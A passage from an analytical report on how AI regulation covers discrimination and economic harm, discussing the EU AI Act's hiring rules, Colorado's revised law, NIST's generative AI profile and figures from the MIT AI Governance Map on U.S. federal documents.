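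Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that both fields can neglect problems they share. The high percentage is weak evidence that this has happened, because a paper on biased mortgages has no particular reason to discuss bioweapons. A specific harm that each field had left to the other would be better evidence.

### Hiring under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, note that the process for managing risk also differs between the two. Discrimination in hiring falls mainly under the rules for systems.

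The Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Its supplier will have to run a risk management process, keep technical documentation and register the system. The classification depends on what the software is for, so a supplier does not first have to decide whether a slanted summary is a representational or an allocative harm.

The same part of the Act covers software that monitors workers, allocates tasks according to their behaviour or helps an employer decide whom to promote or dismiss. It therefore covers some of the harms to job quality in DeepMind's socioeconomic area. It does not protect the translator from competition with AI, because a publisher that buys translation software is not using it to manage or dismiss anyone.

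For the most capable general-purpose models, developers can follow a voluntary code of practice that appeared in July 2025. It specifies four systemic risks, which signatories must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Discrimination is not on this list, which closely resembles those in the companies' own frameworks. The code also tells developers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and discrimination could qualify as one. But a developer has to make the case for including it, while cyberattacks are already on the list.

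Suppose hundreds of employers use hiring tools based on one biased model. Under the rules for systems, each supplier has to deal with the bias in its own product, so many of them may do the same work. The developer could correct the bias once for everybody, but under the code it might conclude that the bias is not a systemic risk and leave it to the suppliers. The duties for hiring systems do not apply yet, so nobody can check whether this happens.

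Those duties were due to apply in August 2026. An agreement of 7 May moved them to December 2027, according to Jaganathan (2026) in *Daily Briefing*, a news digest that cites the law firm Covington & Burling. Golpayegani's team report that the amendments came into force in July, and that European standards bodies had missed the deadline for the full set of harmonised standards meant to explain how to comply. Until the duties apply, a rejected applicant has to rely on Europe's ordinary discrimination law.

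The May agreement also added prohibitions on AI-generated sexual images of people who did not consent and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, effective from 2 December 2026. Jiao's team had found that general taxonomies had no adequate category for the sexualisation of children, but legislators can ban a specific act without such a category.

### Colorado and the federal framework

Colorado's 2024 law addressed discrimination more directly. According to Securiti's *Global AI Regulations Roundup* (2026), it required developers to assess and reduce discriminatory outcomes in important uses such as hiring, lending and education. The AI company xAI challenged the law in court, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side in April 2026.

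The following month, Colorado removed the duties on algorithmic discrimination, and the revised law relies on notice instead, according to Jaganathan (2026) in *AI Governance & Ethics Briefing*. Applicants can learn from a notice that software helped to assess them, but not that it wrote warmer summaries of similar people from another group.

After the change, American employment law still prohibits employers from rejecting people because of their race, including when they use software to do it. Under the 2024 law, the applicants' case would have come under two sets of rules, one that required a search for bias in advance and one that allows a claim afterwards. Losing the first set matters more than the overlap suggests, because people who never see the other summaries are unlikely to know they have a claim.

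In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI risk framework. Three of the twelve risks in NIST's companion profile for generative AI are closely related to these subjects: information integrity, harmful bias and homogenization, and environmental impacts.

The instruction did not by itself alter the profile, which organisations may follow or ignore. If the word "bias" were deleted from it, staff at a company that uses the profile as a checklist might stop testing for bias because it no longer had a heading, though an employer's legal duties would stay the same. The translator would lose little from such a revision because the profile has no category for employment.

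### What governance documents cover

*The MIT AI Governance Map*, a larger project from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, sorts more than 1,000 laws and other official documents by the harms they mention, using the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository. The documents come from AGORA, an archive run by Georgetown University's CSET, as it stood on 23 March 2026.

The team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to sort the documents into subdomains. They chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. Security weaknesses, governance failure, unreliable performance, privacy and transparency appear in the most documents. The devaluation of human effort and the concentration of power are among the five least covered subdomains, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which also warns that the model tends to overestimate coverage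 in documents that use governance language.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures for 684 of these documents. All are from the U.S. federal government, date from January 2020 to January 2026, and include proposals as well as laws in force. A document counts as detailed on a risk if it describes clear measures against that risk, usually in a paragraph or more.

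| Subdomain | Documents that mention it | Detailed documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 (12.7%) | 37 |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 (5.6%) | 17 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 84 (12.3%) | 32 |
| Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | 21 (3.1%) | 1 |
| Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | 36 (5.3%) | 7 |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 16 (2.3%) | 0 |
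| Competitive dynamics | 251 (36.7%) | 41 |
| Governance failure | 267 (39.0%) | 107 |
| Environmental harm | 38 (5.6%) | 2 |

The last six rows make up the repository's socioeconomic and environmental domain. At least 39 per cent of the documents deal with this domain, but at most 11 per cent (73 documents, assuming none appears in two rows) mention inequality, employment, creative work or the concentration of power. The higher figure comes from competitive dynamics and governance failure, the two subdomains that Slattery's team added to DeepMind's scheme. Hung and colleagues also treat these two separately, as closer to the safety of AI systems. Whether economic harm looks well covered or neglected therefore depends on where these two subdomains are placed.

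The boundary between unfair discrimination and unequal performance probably leads to double counting. In the repository's collection of taxonomies, unequal performance appears in only a quarter as many documents as unfair discrimination, but in the federal documents the two appear in almost the same number. One explanation is that a sentence about preventing biased results for protected groups fits both definitions, and the model rates every document on every subdomain. Rowe and colleagues also matched biased hiring with both subdomains when they compared their Reddit taxonomy with the repository. Hung's team do not report how many documents mention both, so the number that mention at least one could be anywhere from 87 to 171.

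Other comparisons also find more attention to discrimination than to economic harm. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) matches its categories with those of other frameworks and finds that bias, privacy and security have the broadest coverage. It scores each framework on its best match in a category, so a framework that covers one form of bias can score as highly as one that covers many. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 laws, policies and similar instruments from 0 to 3 on 29 risks. The average was 0.64, and economic and societal risks were almost entirely unaddressed. The scores are one person's judgments, but they agree with the federal figures.

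Hung and colleagues suggest that economic risks get little attention because they raise questions of distribution, which are hard to agree on. Discrimination already has a body of law that officials can extend to AI. Both explanations are reasonable, but counting documents cannot confirm either. The count gives a minor proposal the same weight as a major executive order, and many of the documents have no force. Of the binding documents in the wider mapping, only 44 per cent were in effect and 43 per cent were defunct, according to a summary of the MIT AI Risk Repository's April 2026 report.

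The low figures for economic harm do not prove that the law ignores it either, because AGORA generally leaves out laws that do not deal specifically with AI, such as those on unemployment benefits, redundancy pay and competition. These laws can help people who lose work to a language model. They do less for a self-employed translator, who often has no right to redundancy pay, and nothing for a graduate who misses out on a first job because an employer never advertised it. The lack of attention in AI policy is more likely to be a real gap in protection for these two groups, because the general law was not written for them.
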